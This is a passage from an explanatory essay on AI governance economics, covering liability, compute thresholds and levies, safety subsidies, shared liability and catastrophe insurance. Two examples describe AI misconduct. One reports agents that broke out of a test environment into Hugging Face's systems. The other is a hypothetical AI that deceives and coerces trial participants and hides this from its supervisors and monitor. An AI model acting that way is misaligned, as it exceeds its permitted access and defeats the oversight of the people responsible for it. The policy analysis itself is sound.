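# Combining liability, compute rules and subsidies for frontier AI safety

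## The two market failures and the three instruments

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems and are known in the field as labs. Each lab decides for itself how large a system to train, how carefully to test it, and how much to spend on safety research, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Many people affected by these decisions have no part in making them.

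A market failure occurs when firms acting in their own interest make choices that are worse for society than others available to them. Frontier AI has at least two such failures. Part of the risk falls on people outside the labs, and part of the benefit of safety research goes to rival labs that didn't pay for it. Governments can respond with liability for harm, rules or taxes on computing power, and subsidies for safety research.

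### What a lab decides

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, is a lab's main input. Engineers count it in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that divide their compute among serving customers, research into stronger models, and research into safety. All three use the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others. In the full-speed case, Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to research into stronger models, 5 percent to safety research, and 45 percent to customers. Gan does not present these shares as measurements of any real lab.

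In economics, a margin is a choice that a firm can adjust slightly up or down. A lab's choices can differ from what society would want on three margins: how much compute it uses, how much care it takes with its own systems (testing, isolating, monitoring and securing them), and how much safety knowledge it produces that others could use too. Care and knowledge compete for the same engineers, but knowledge can have wider benefits. A better barrier around one lab's test environment protects people from that lab's systems, while a published method for detecting when a model is lying can protect people from every lab's systems.

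A lab adds compute until the next chip is no longer worth its cost, counting both the revenue and the better chance of getting ahead of rivals. It counts the added danger only as far as that danger threatens the lab itself. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the gap between the risk a lab's speed adds and the part the lab bears. In the model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's commercial stake, whichever lab caused it, so with three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds for the industry. The labs ignore losses to everyone else. Gan also leaves those losses, along with consumers' gains, out of the benchmark in which the labs coordinate, so the benchmark shows what labs would agree among themselves, which may differ from what is best for society.

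Less compute is not necessarily safer. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development gives safety knowledge time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent at each level. In a version of Gan's model where the only danger comes from use and stays constant, delay raises the total risk.

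### Risk that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about the harm from factory smoke and the benefit from the spread of knowledge. Pigou did not use the word "externality", but he described both kinds of market failure found in frontier AI.

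A breach in July 2026 is an example of the harmful kind. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these tests under reduced safeguards, and the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, but not its products or customer data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. It had no say in the test or the safeguards, which OpenAI had chosen.

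OpenAI bore some of the cost, since it delayed training runs and rebuilt its security, but an externality requires only that others bear part of the cost. The breach also involved the care margin. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers attribute the breach to a badly configured test and doubt that it belongs to a new category of risk. If they are right, the breach is even more clearly a case of too little care.

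Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI and instead asked it for $100 million worth of computing power so that developers and researchers could build better defences. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his interview with CNN, says this was partly because a company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with the largest AI developers. A public interest law group did sue OpenAI in September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and asks for an injunction. An injunction might change how OpenAI runs its tests, but it would not by itself pay for Hugging Face's clean-up.

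Labs do have private reasons to take care, and for some harms these are strong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a safer model, and the provider earns something from making the model safer even if nobody blames the provider for the accident. But the provider and the agency bargain over the fee, and the provider gets only part of the gain. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest too little in safety, while competition generally pushes the businesses buying access to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

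In Tsoy's model, which covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, the costs of an accident fall on a business that has a contract with the provider. Hugging Face was a bystander harmed by a test, and it had no fee to bargain over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. One of its examples is a person whose likeness someone else uses to make a sexual image without consent.

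### Safety knowledge that rivals get free

The beneficial externality is a knowledge spillover. When a lab finds a better way to test or control AI systems and the finding gets out, other labs can use it without paying.

In the extreme case, such a finding is a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can shut others out. Use depletes an oil reserve, and its owner can fence it off. Ocean fish also run out, but it is hard to keep other boats away. Reading a journal doesn't use it up, but its publisher can restrict access. A stable climate is a public good because one party's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. The same is true of a published safety method, while a secret one is closer to the journal because its holder can restrict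 access.

Public goods invite free-riding. Each lab can wait for the others' safety results, and if all of them wait, little research gets done. Upfront costs make this worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has large spillovers and large costs that must be paid before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and concludes that public grants remain essential. It also acknowledges that the mix of exploratory and incremental work that AI safety will need is unclear. That mix affects how much grant funding is needed, because incremental work on a lab's own product spills over less, and the lab has more reason to pay for it on its own.

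Nobody has measured the size of the shortfall well. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that labs invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making systems powerful as in making them safe. The ratio is striking but does not prove underinvestment, since nobody knows what the right ratio would be. Private actors also supply some public goods. Blomquist and colleagues note that an actor with enough at stake may supply one alone, whatever the others do. They are referring to powerful states, but a lab with a dominant share of the market might reason the same way.

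Making labs pay for the harm they cause would not close this gap. In a hypothetical example, a research project costs $10 million and would cut the expected harm from each of three labs' systems by $6 million, or $18 million in all. A lab that bears a third of the harm it causes gains $2 million from the project and turns it down. If every lab has to pay for its harm in full, the project is worth $6 million to the lab considering it. That is still less than the cost, so the lab turns it down again, although society would have come out $8 million ahead. The two rivals would have saved the other $12 million in damages. Full payment for harm therefore increases the spillover between labs from $4 million to $12 million.

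A grant of just over $4 million would now be enough to change the decision. Without full payment for harm, the grant would have to exceed $8 million, and each lab would still ignore two thirds of the harm when choosing its compute and care. Economists generalise from cases like this to the rule that two independent failures usually need two instruments.

In principle, the lab could sell the finding. Each rival that pays in full for the harm it causes would spend up to $6 million on it, and the project would go ahead. But the lab would have to keep the finding from anyone who had not paid, which is hard when the idea fits in a few pages. If the lab keeps it secret and the sale falls through, the rivals' systems stay more dangerous than they need to be.

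### The instruments

The textbook remedy for a harmful externality is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If one more hour on a group of chips imposed $5 of expected harm on outsiders, the tax would be $5 an hour. A lab would give up the hours that were worth less than $5 to it and pay the tax on the rest. It would then internalise the harm, meaning that it would pay for the harm it does to others, and no official would have to judge which uses of the chips were worthwhile. A rate below the harm leaves part of the externality in place. Faivre and Cen cite two conditions under which such taxes work badly: when nobody can estimate the harm well, and when the government cannot adjust the tax for everything that affects the harm. Both seem likely to hold for frontier AI. The remedy for a beneficial externality is a subsidy equal to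 the benefit that others receive.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence, a lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was careful. Both rules affect how much care a lab takes. Strict liability also affects how much compute it uses, because even a careful lab pays for the accidents that remain and so has a reason to do less of whatever causes them. Strict liability resembles a Pigouvian tax that a court collects after the harm, except that the money goes to the victim instead of the treasury. These effects depend on someone suing, the court being able to attribute the harm to the lab, and the lab being able to pay the full damages (a lab that can't is "judgment-proof"). Lotz notes that a 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

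Compute rules apply before any harm occurs. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as a duty to test a system or report on it. A compute levy is a tax on chips, computing time or operations used. A government could also require labs to use a set share of their compute for safety research. The levy affects how much compute labs use, and a threshold can also affect how much care they take if its duties concern testing or security. The levy's weakness as a Pigouvian tax is that compute is only a proxy for harm. Two labs that use the same amount of compute pay the same levy even if only one isolates its tests well.

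A safety subsidy is public money, tax relief or computing time for safety research, and it acts on the knowledge margin. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* counts tax credits for such research among policies that work through rewards, whereas traditional regulation works through mandates and penalties. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose such a credit because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This also limits the credit's effect, because a lab that collects it has as much reason as before to train the next large system quickly and no new reason to watch its own tests. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work advances capabilities, so a safety subsidy may do so too.

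Liability and compute rules are broad instruments because they affect the whole activity of developing and running frontier AI, while the subsidy targets one input, safety research. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) follows AI from chip makers through cloud companies and developers to end users, and argues that interventions get blunter the further upstream they are. A tax on chips, for example, would fall on weather forecasting as well as on frontier training runs. Liability is more flexible because it lets the lab find the cheapest remedy, whether that is a smaller training run, a better-isolated test or a later release, whereas a subsidy pays only for what officials have managed to define as safety research.

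## How liability makes labs bear risk, and where it falls short

Liability affects a lab's choices through the damages the lab expects to pay. Before it pays anything, someone has to be injured, find out that an AI system played a part, sue the right company, prove the case and collect the money. The lab can weigh the chance of all this against the cost of preventing the injury.

In a hypothetical example, a test has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected harm is $2 million. If victims sue in half of such cases and win half of those suits, the lab expects to pay $500,000. It will spend up to that much on a precaution that removes the danger, although one costing nearly $2 million would be worthwhile for society.

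### From injury to precaution

In the United States, suits over accidental harm mostly fall under tort law, which state courts have built up case by case and legislatures can change. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so a lab owes it to bystanders too. One of the paper's hypothetical cases resembles the breach of Hugging Face two years later. In the hypothetical, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe et al. consider it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law.

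Courts consider precedent, expert opinion and industry standards when deciding whether a lab was negligent, and they treat the breach of a relevant safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Proving causation may be harder. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which system. Even when the system is known, the developer, a company that modified the model and the user may all have contributed to the harm.

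Liability also falls short when criminals misuse a model, because a lab is usually not liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. Labs have weakened this defence by warning publicly about misuse. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

Most viable claims end in a settlement, and those that reach judgment can take years. A settlement costs the lab money but creates no precedent, so other labs learn little about what courts will require of them. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that legislatures should therefore state the rules in advance, because labs change their behaviour in response to the liability they expect, and they can form that expectation before anyone wins a case.

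### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence and strict liability can lead a lab to take the same care but carry out different amounts of activity. Suppose each of a lab's training runs causes an expected $8 million of harm to outsiders, and better isolation would cut that to $3 million at a cost of $1 million a run. Under negligence, a court would find the lab careless if it saved the $1 million and left others to bear $5 million more in expected harm, so the lab isolates its runs. Having taken reasonable care, it owes nothing for the remaining $3 million, and it goes ahead with every run worth more than $1 million to it. Under strict liability, it would still isolate its runs but would also have to pay for the remaining harm, so it would go ahead only with runs worth more than $4 million to it.

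Under strict liability the lab also isolates its runs, because spending $1 million on isolation saves it $5 million in damages. But it still pays for the remaining harm. Each run costs it an extra $4 million, so it drops runs worth less than that. If nobody outside the lab benefits from those runs, society is better off without them.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses a driving example to explain why negligence doesn't account for the scale of an activity. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a lab had run the usual safety tests on a system, but not whether the lab should have built it.

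The usual negligence tests may also be too weak. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that courts in practice tend to compare a defendant's conduct with industry best practice, so if the whole industry does little, a lab can meet the standard cheaply. Strict liability gives a lab a reason to look for precautions that nobody uses yet, because any harm it prevents saves it money. This matters more for frontier AI than for an established technology, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

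Negligence liability can discourage a lab from looking for risks. A memo describing a risk may help a plaintiff show that the lab knew about it, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that labs may investigate and document risks less as a result. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, count them as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain risks.

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how risky it is, how far care can reduce the risk, how valuable it is and how common it is. Frontier AI might qualify, but courts rarely add to the list, and they usually don't apply the doctrine to a dangerous object once its maker has given up control of it. Product liability law is partly strict in many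 states, but most courts that have considered the question don't treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. Existing law therefore seems more likely to impose strict liability for harm from a lab's own experiments than for harm from a model after its release.

### Harm larger than the lab can pay

Strict liability can't make a lab pay more than it has, a limit known as the judgment-proof problem. If a firm worth $800 billion causes $5 trillion of harm, it bears at most 16 percent of the loss, and the victims bear at least $4.2 trillion. The firm's share would probably be lower, because its market value depends on expected profits, and a catastrophe would wipe out some of them.

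If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $5 billion, of which the firm bears $800 million. It will not spend $2 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would bring society a net gain of $3 billion. It has even less incentive to limit the damage. A measure that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $4 billion to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way.

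How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The $800 billion firm could pay for the hurricane damage but only 5 percent of the pandemic's cost.

Trout considers a much smaller loss of $20 billion, which he takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay depended on whether their investors would invest more after a disaster. Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main distortion, and gives more weight to the race for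 market share and to founders' overconfidence. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

That is a guess about two people, and $20 billion is only 1/250 of the loss in the example above. The general effect has better support. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of it, and one in which an insurance requirement helped. He also reports that, in theory, a firm that expects to go bankrupt may instead spend freely on prevention, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. But this effect fades as the accident becomes less likely, so it offers little protection against rare catastrophes.

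In the worst cases, there may be no victims left to sue or courts left to hear them. Even when courts still work, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making labs pay before a catastrophe happens. He argues that some smaller accidents show that a system could have caused one. A lab can pay for such an accident but not for a catastrophe, so he says courts should add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to cover the catastrophe's expected harm. He explains the idea at length in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Harvard College (2026) lists it with strict liability and compulsory insurance in its announcement of his talk that February.

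In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system that monitors it. The 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

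This award makes the lab face the full $2 billion in advance only if deployment is certain to lead to the smaller accident and a successful suit over it. Otherwise, the award must be larger. Suppose that a compensable incident has a 1 percent chance of happening, a related catastrophe costing $10 trillion has a 0.01 percent chance, and the lab can pay $500 billion. The catastrophe would leave $9.5 trillion unpaid, and 0.01 percent of that is $950 million in expected harm. Because the lab has only a 1 percent chance of facing the smaller case, that case must carry an extra $95 billion in damages for the lab to expect to pay the $950 million. The lab also expects to pay $50 million for the catastrophe itself, so it faces the full expected harm of $1 billion.

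To calculate the $95 billion award, a court would need to know how likely both events were when the lab made its decision, how much harm the catastrophe would have done, and how much of that harm the lab could have paid for. Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and the award is very sensitive to them. An expert who put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.001 percent would arrive at $9.5 billion, and one who put it at 0.1 percent at $950 billion, which is more than the lab has.

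The court would also have to decide whether the two risks are connected. If the cheapest way to prevent another small incident doesn't also reduce the risk of catastrophe, punitive damages could lead the lab to prevent incidents that would have served as warnings while leaving the larger risk in place. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper. He would tie the award closely to how much measures against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk.

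The method also depends on having enough near misses for each catastrophe. The example assumes 100 incidents for every catastrophe. With only ten, the extra award would have to be $950 billion, and the lab would again be unable to pay. More generally, Weil argues that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI. Weil sees no strong reason to think that near misses will be rare, but he accepts that the method would work badly if labs expected them to be.

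Existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the victim's actual loss. In the clinical trial, the multiple would be 200. Weil knows of no precedent for basing such an award on harm that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislation is more likely to achieve them.

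Someone also has to bring the case. A jury might look for a near miss in an event like the breach of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face chose not to sue, and another group's suit asks for an injunction. A surcharge of billions of dollars would give future victims a strong reason to sue, but also a reason to exaggerate how close they came to catastrophe.

### The dispute over relying on courts

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as useful but secondary, and would probably choose regulation by a government agency if they had to pick one. Weil's article, written as a reply to them, would make liability the main instrument. Each side would still use some of the other's preferred instrument, and the section "When two instruments do better than one" gives the case for combining them.

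They agree that ordinary damages can't deter a harm greater than the company's worth, and that courts develop doctrine slowly. Weil proposes punitive damages for the first problem and early legislation for the second. Early legislation seems the stronger answer because it needs only a clear statute, whereas punitive damages require a figure that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Another objection is that damages deter a lab only if the people running it believe it may have to pay. Raising damages doesn't help if they think an accident won't happen, and van der Merwe and colleagues fear a "winner's curse", in which the lab that most underestimates the danger moves fastest. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a system's dangerous capabilities. A lab could not deploy the system until it had either persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable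 price or raised enough extra capital to cover itself.

The two sides differ more sharply on innovation. AI development also benefits people who don't pay for it, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would stop projects whose benefits to society exceed their harms. Suppose a project is worth $5 million to the lab and $6 million to outsiders, and its expected harm is $8 million. Society gains $3 million from it, but a strictly liable lab would expect to lose $3 million and would cancel it. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly rather than let labs leave the harm to others. In this case, a $6 million subsidy would restore the project, and the lab would still have a reason to make it safer. This works only if the government can identify the benefit and pay for it.

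Van der Merwe and colleagues also question whether judges and juries can assess a lab's technical decisions. Courts can hear experts, but many of the leading ones have professional and social ties to the labs. Weil notes that strict liability removes the hardest of these questions, because the court no longer has to decide what reasonable care would have been. He concedes that estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder, but regulators have to make a similar estimate earlier, when they decide how strict their rules should be. A jury at least knows how the system failed. But a regulator can revise a rule as evidence comes in, while a jury has to settle on one damages figure.

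Weil concedes that liability does not cover some harms. Nobody can bring an ordinary tort suit over damage to an election or to public debate, and some chains of causation are too long for a court to follow. In his example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and an OpenAI system then causes harm. Meta has added to the risk, but no court would hold it liable. Weil also accepts that labs may move to countries with weaker rules, that judgments are hard to enforce abroad, and that a private company may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government.

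### Making other labs share the bill

Friedman proposes to deal with judgment-proofness through shared residual liability. When a lab causes a catastrophe that it can't fully pay for, the other frontier labs would pay the remainder. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which surviving insurers cover the obligations of one that fails. Each lab's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

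If three more firms worth $800 billion each shared liability with the one in the earlier example, the four could pay up to $3.2 trillion of the $5 trillion, or 64 percent instead of 16. In the comments on his summary, Weil estimates that similar joint liability would increase the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. The real increase could be much smaller, because a catastrophe could reduce the value of every lab at once. Gan's model assumes this happens, which would leave the other labs with nothing to contribute.

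The lab that causes the disaster loses no more than before, since it was already going to lose everything. Only the other labs can improve its behaviour, and they now stand to lose up to $2.4 trillion if it causes a disaster. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, commission outside audits and share methods for detecting dangerous AI behaviour. A lab would have more reason to share a good method with its rivals, because doing so reduces the damages it might have to help pay. This would reduce the knowledge spillover described in the previous section, but only for catastrophes large enough to bankrupt a lab.

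For this to work, labs must see what their rivals are doing, but they keep much of their work secret. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that labs can cooperate. The formula for dividing the bill is also a problem, because compute, model size and revenue measure how big a lab is but are weak indicators of how carefully it runs its tests. A lab that improved its security might therefore see no change in its share.

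The arrangement could also make labs less careful, if they expect others to pay for their mistakes. Friedman's cleanest solution is to make the responsible lab use up all its assets before the others pay anything. But he hesitates to require this in every case, since bankruptcy might end useful safety research or put the lab's technology into worse hands. One alternative is to let the others pay sooner and treat the money as a loan. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first lab liable, because if they rarely do, the others face little risk of having to pay.

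### What insurers cover

Insurance turns a possible future bill for damages into a regular payment. A lab that ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster will still notice a premium that reflects it. If the insurer lowers the premium for better precautions, the lab has a reason to adopt them now.

Trout reports that at the end of 2025, brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the small AI harms seen by then, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute the claims. More insurers were also adding AI exclusions to their contracts, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Insurers can change their terms at each renewal, so coverage may have changed since.

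Insurance policies already excluded most catastrophes. They almost always did not cover warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm or the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payout on any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is "largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI". He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the market growing, although the company did not fund his paper.

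### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also increase risk, because a company has less reason to avoid losses that its insurer will cover. Trout therefore asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk more than make up for this moral hazard. They can do so only if companies have failings that insurers can correct, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and if insurers have a reason to inspect, advise and refuse cover rather than just collect premiums and wait for claims.

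He finds that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from large, rare accidents that hurt third parties. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. It appears to have reduced the harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it sometimes made matters worse for frequent small releases. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and those that specialise in one industry learn more about it. Mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure, have a direct interest in preventing losses. A single insurer for the whole industry also keeps more of the benefit from its safety research, because no competitor can use the results to undercut it.

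The liability rule also affects how insurers try to reduce their payments. They can prevent accidents or help customers avoid blame for them. Cyber insurers, for example, have sometimes hired lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because a better method adopted by one customer could make the others look careless. Insurers have less to gain from hiding information or keeping standards low under strict liability.

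Trout's proposed mandate follows from these conditions. It would require each of the few developers at the frontier to carry about $2 billion or more in insurance, only for named catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. They would need a high financial rating, and labs could not use a "captive", an insurer that a firm owns to cover only itself. This is stricter than Weil's version, which lets a lab with enough capital insure itself. Trout objects that self-insurance would not correct the lab's overconfidence.

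He contrasts this with a broad mandate that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover and allow exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete on price to cover the remaining risks, and have little reason to study any one lab closely.

The market would probably not supply the larger policies without help. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or about $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the market to stop offering cover well below $2 billion. He would encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, have the government force insurers to offer the cover jointly.

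Even $2 billion of insurance would cover only 0.04 percent of a $5 trillion loss. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so no private policy could pay for a disaster of that size. Insurance at this scale therefore does little to solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a lab can't pay the damages it owes. Any safety benefit must come from inspections, conditions of cover and annual premiums.

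### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the main example of insurers taking on this role. Utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors in the United States without affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which clarified who was liable, required operators to carry insurance and provided a government backstop. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap on an operator's liability as the maximum insurance available to the industry. In return for a protected market, insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those that rate poorly.

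The pool's ratings correlate with regulators' safety reports, according to Trout. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operating one reactor. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster when they know what to look for. They did much worse with terrorism, which they included in ordinary policies at no extra charge before September 2001.

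Europe's nuclear liability treaty, the Paris Convention, provides compensation in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum amounts as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. It warns that this approach may not carry over easily to AI, because an "AI incident" is harder to recognise than a large release of radiation, and insurers and governments could disagree about what counts as one and how much cover each kind needs.

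Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. Its cap on liability leaves the worst losses with the public, which in his view makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. Regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe without relying on liability, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the most capable AI systems. Trout accepts that a cap can weaken the incentive to take care, but he expects a high cap to have little effect, because beyond some level of damages neither labs nor insurers would take much more care. In effect, they disagree about whether a lab that already faces losing several billion dollars would work harder at safety if it stood to lose everything.

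The other difficulty is pricing the insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers may be unwilling or unable to cover risks of such uncertain size, and that some scholars think insurers' influence on their customers is often overstated. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to tell a safer lab from a more dangerous one. They could still require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, and they could base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as the scale of a lab's operations. These premiums would give labs a reason to build and deploy less, but a lab would not pay less for isolating its tests better.

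## How compute rules work: thresholds, levies and required safety shares

Governments that regulate compute, whether through a threshold, a levy or a required share for safety research, use it as a rough sign of danger because it is easy to check. An insurer does much the same if it bases a lab's premium on the scale of its operations.

### Why compute is easy to regulate

Chips are physical objects, and engineers can count the operations they perform. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that outsiders can detect compute, that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that cloud companies already record much of this information, and proposes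 that they check labs' figures for the government.

A lab can also work out how much compute a training run will need before the run starts. For example, 20,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The lab knows this when it books the chips, but it may not know what the model can do until after training and testing.

Irwin and colleagues note that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and other countries have to rent them. A few governments acting together could therefore regulate most frontier training, while a country with few chips has little to regulate.

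Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. More training compute usually produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. But better algorithms or data can improve a model without extra compute, and the harm a model does also depends on who can use it, how long it stays in use and how well the lab contains it. Nobody could have learned from the amount of compute used to train OpenAI's agents that they could get out of their test environment in July.

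### A threshold that triggers duties

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which face extra duties. Systemic risk means risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

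A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria or learning that it will meet them. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The threshold is a first screen, and its result can be changed. The lab can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. This burden is sensible because the lab knows far more about its model than the Commission does. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

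A threshold gives labs little reason to use less compute unless their planned runs are just above it. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers duties that cost a lab $10 million. A lab planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid the duties by shrinking the run by about a tenth, and would do so if that cost it only $4 million. A lab planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to cut it by nine tenths, so it would pay for the duties instead. Most of the threshold's effect on safety must therefore come from what the duties make labs do.

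Distillation could let a lab get around the Commission's compute counts. The lab trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can give the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission also counts the compute used to train the large model, so a small version of a general-purpose model remains a general-purpose model under the Act.

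The figures are not precise. The Commission also uses compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose. This lower threshold rose from 10²² FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final version, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick. Orrick expects the guidelines to change again as the technology advances. Several American states have also put compute thresholds into law, and the section "Packages that governments have enacted or been offered" compares them.

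### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

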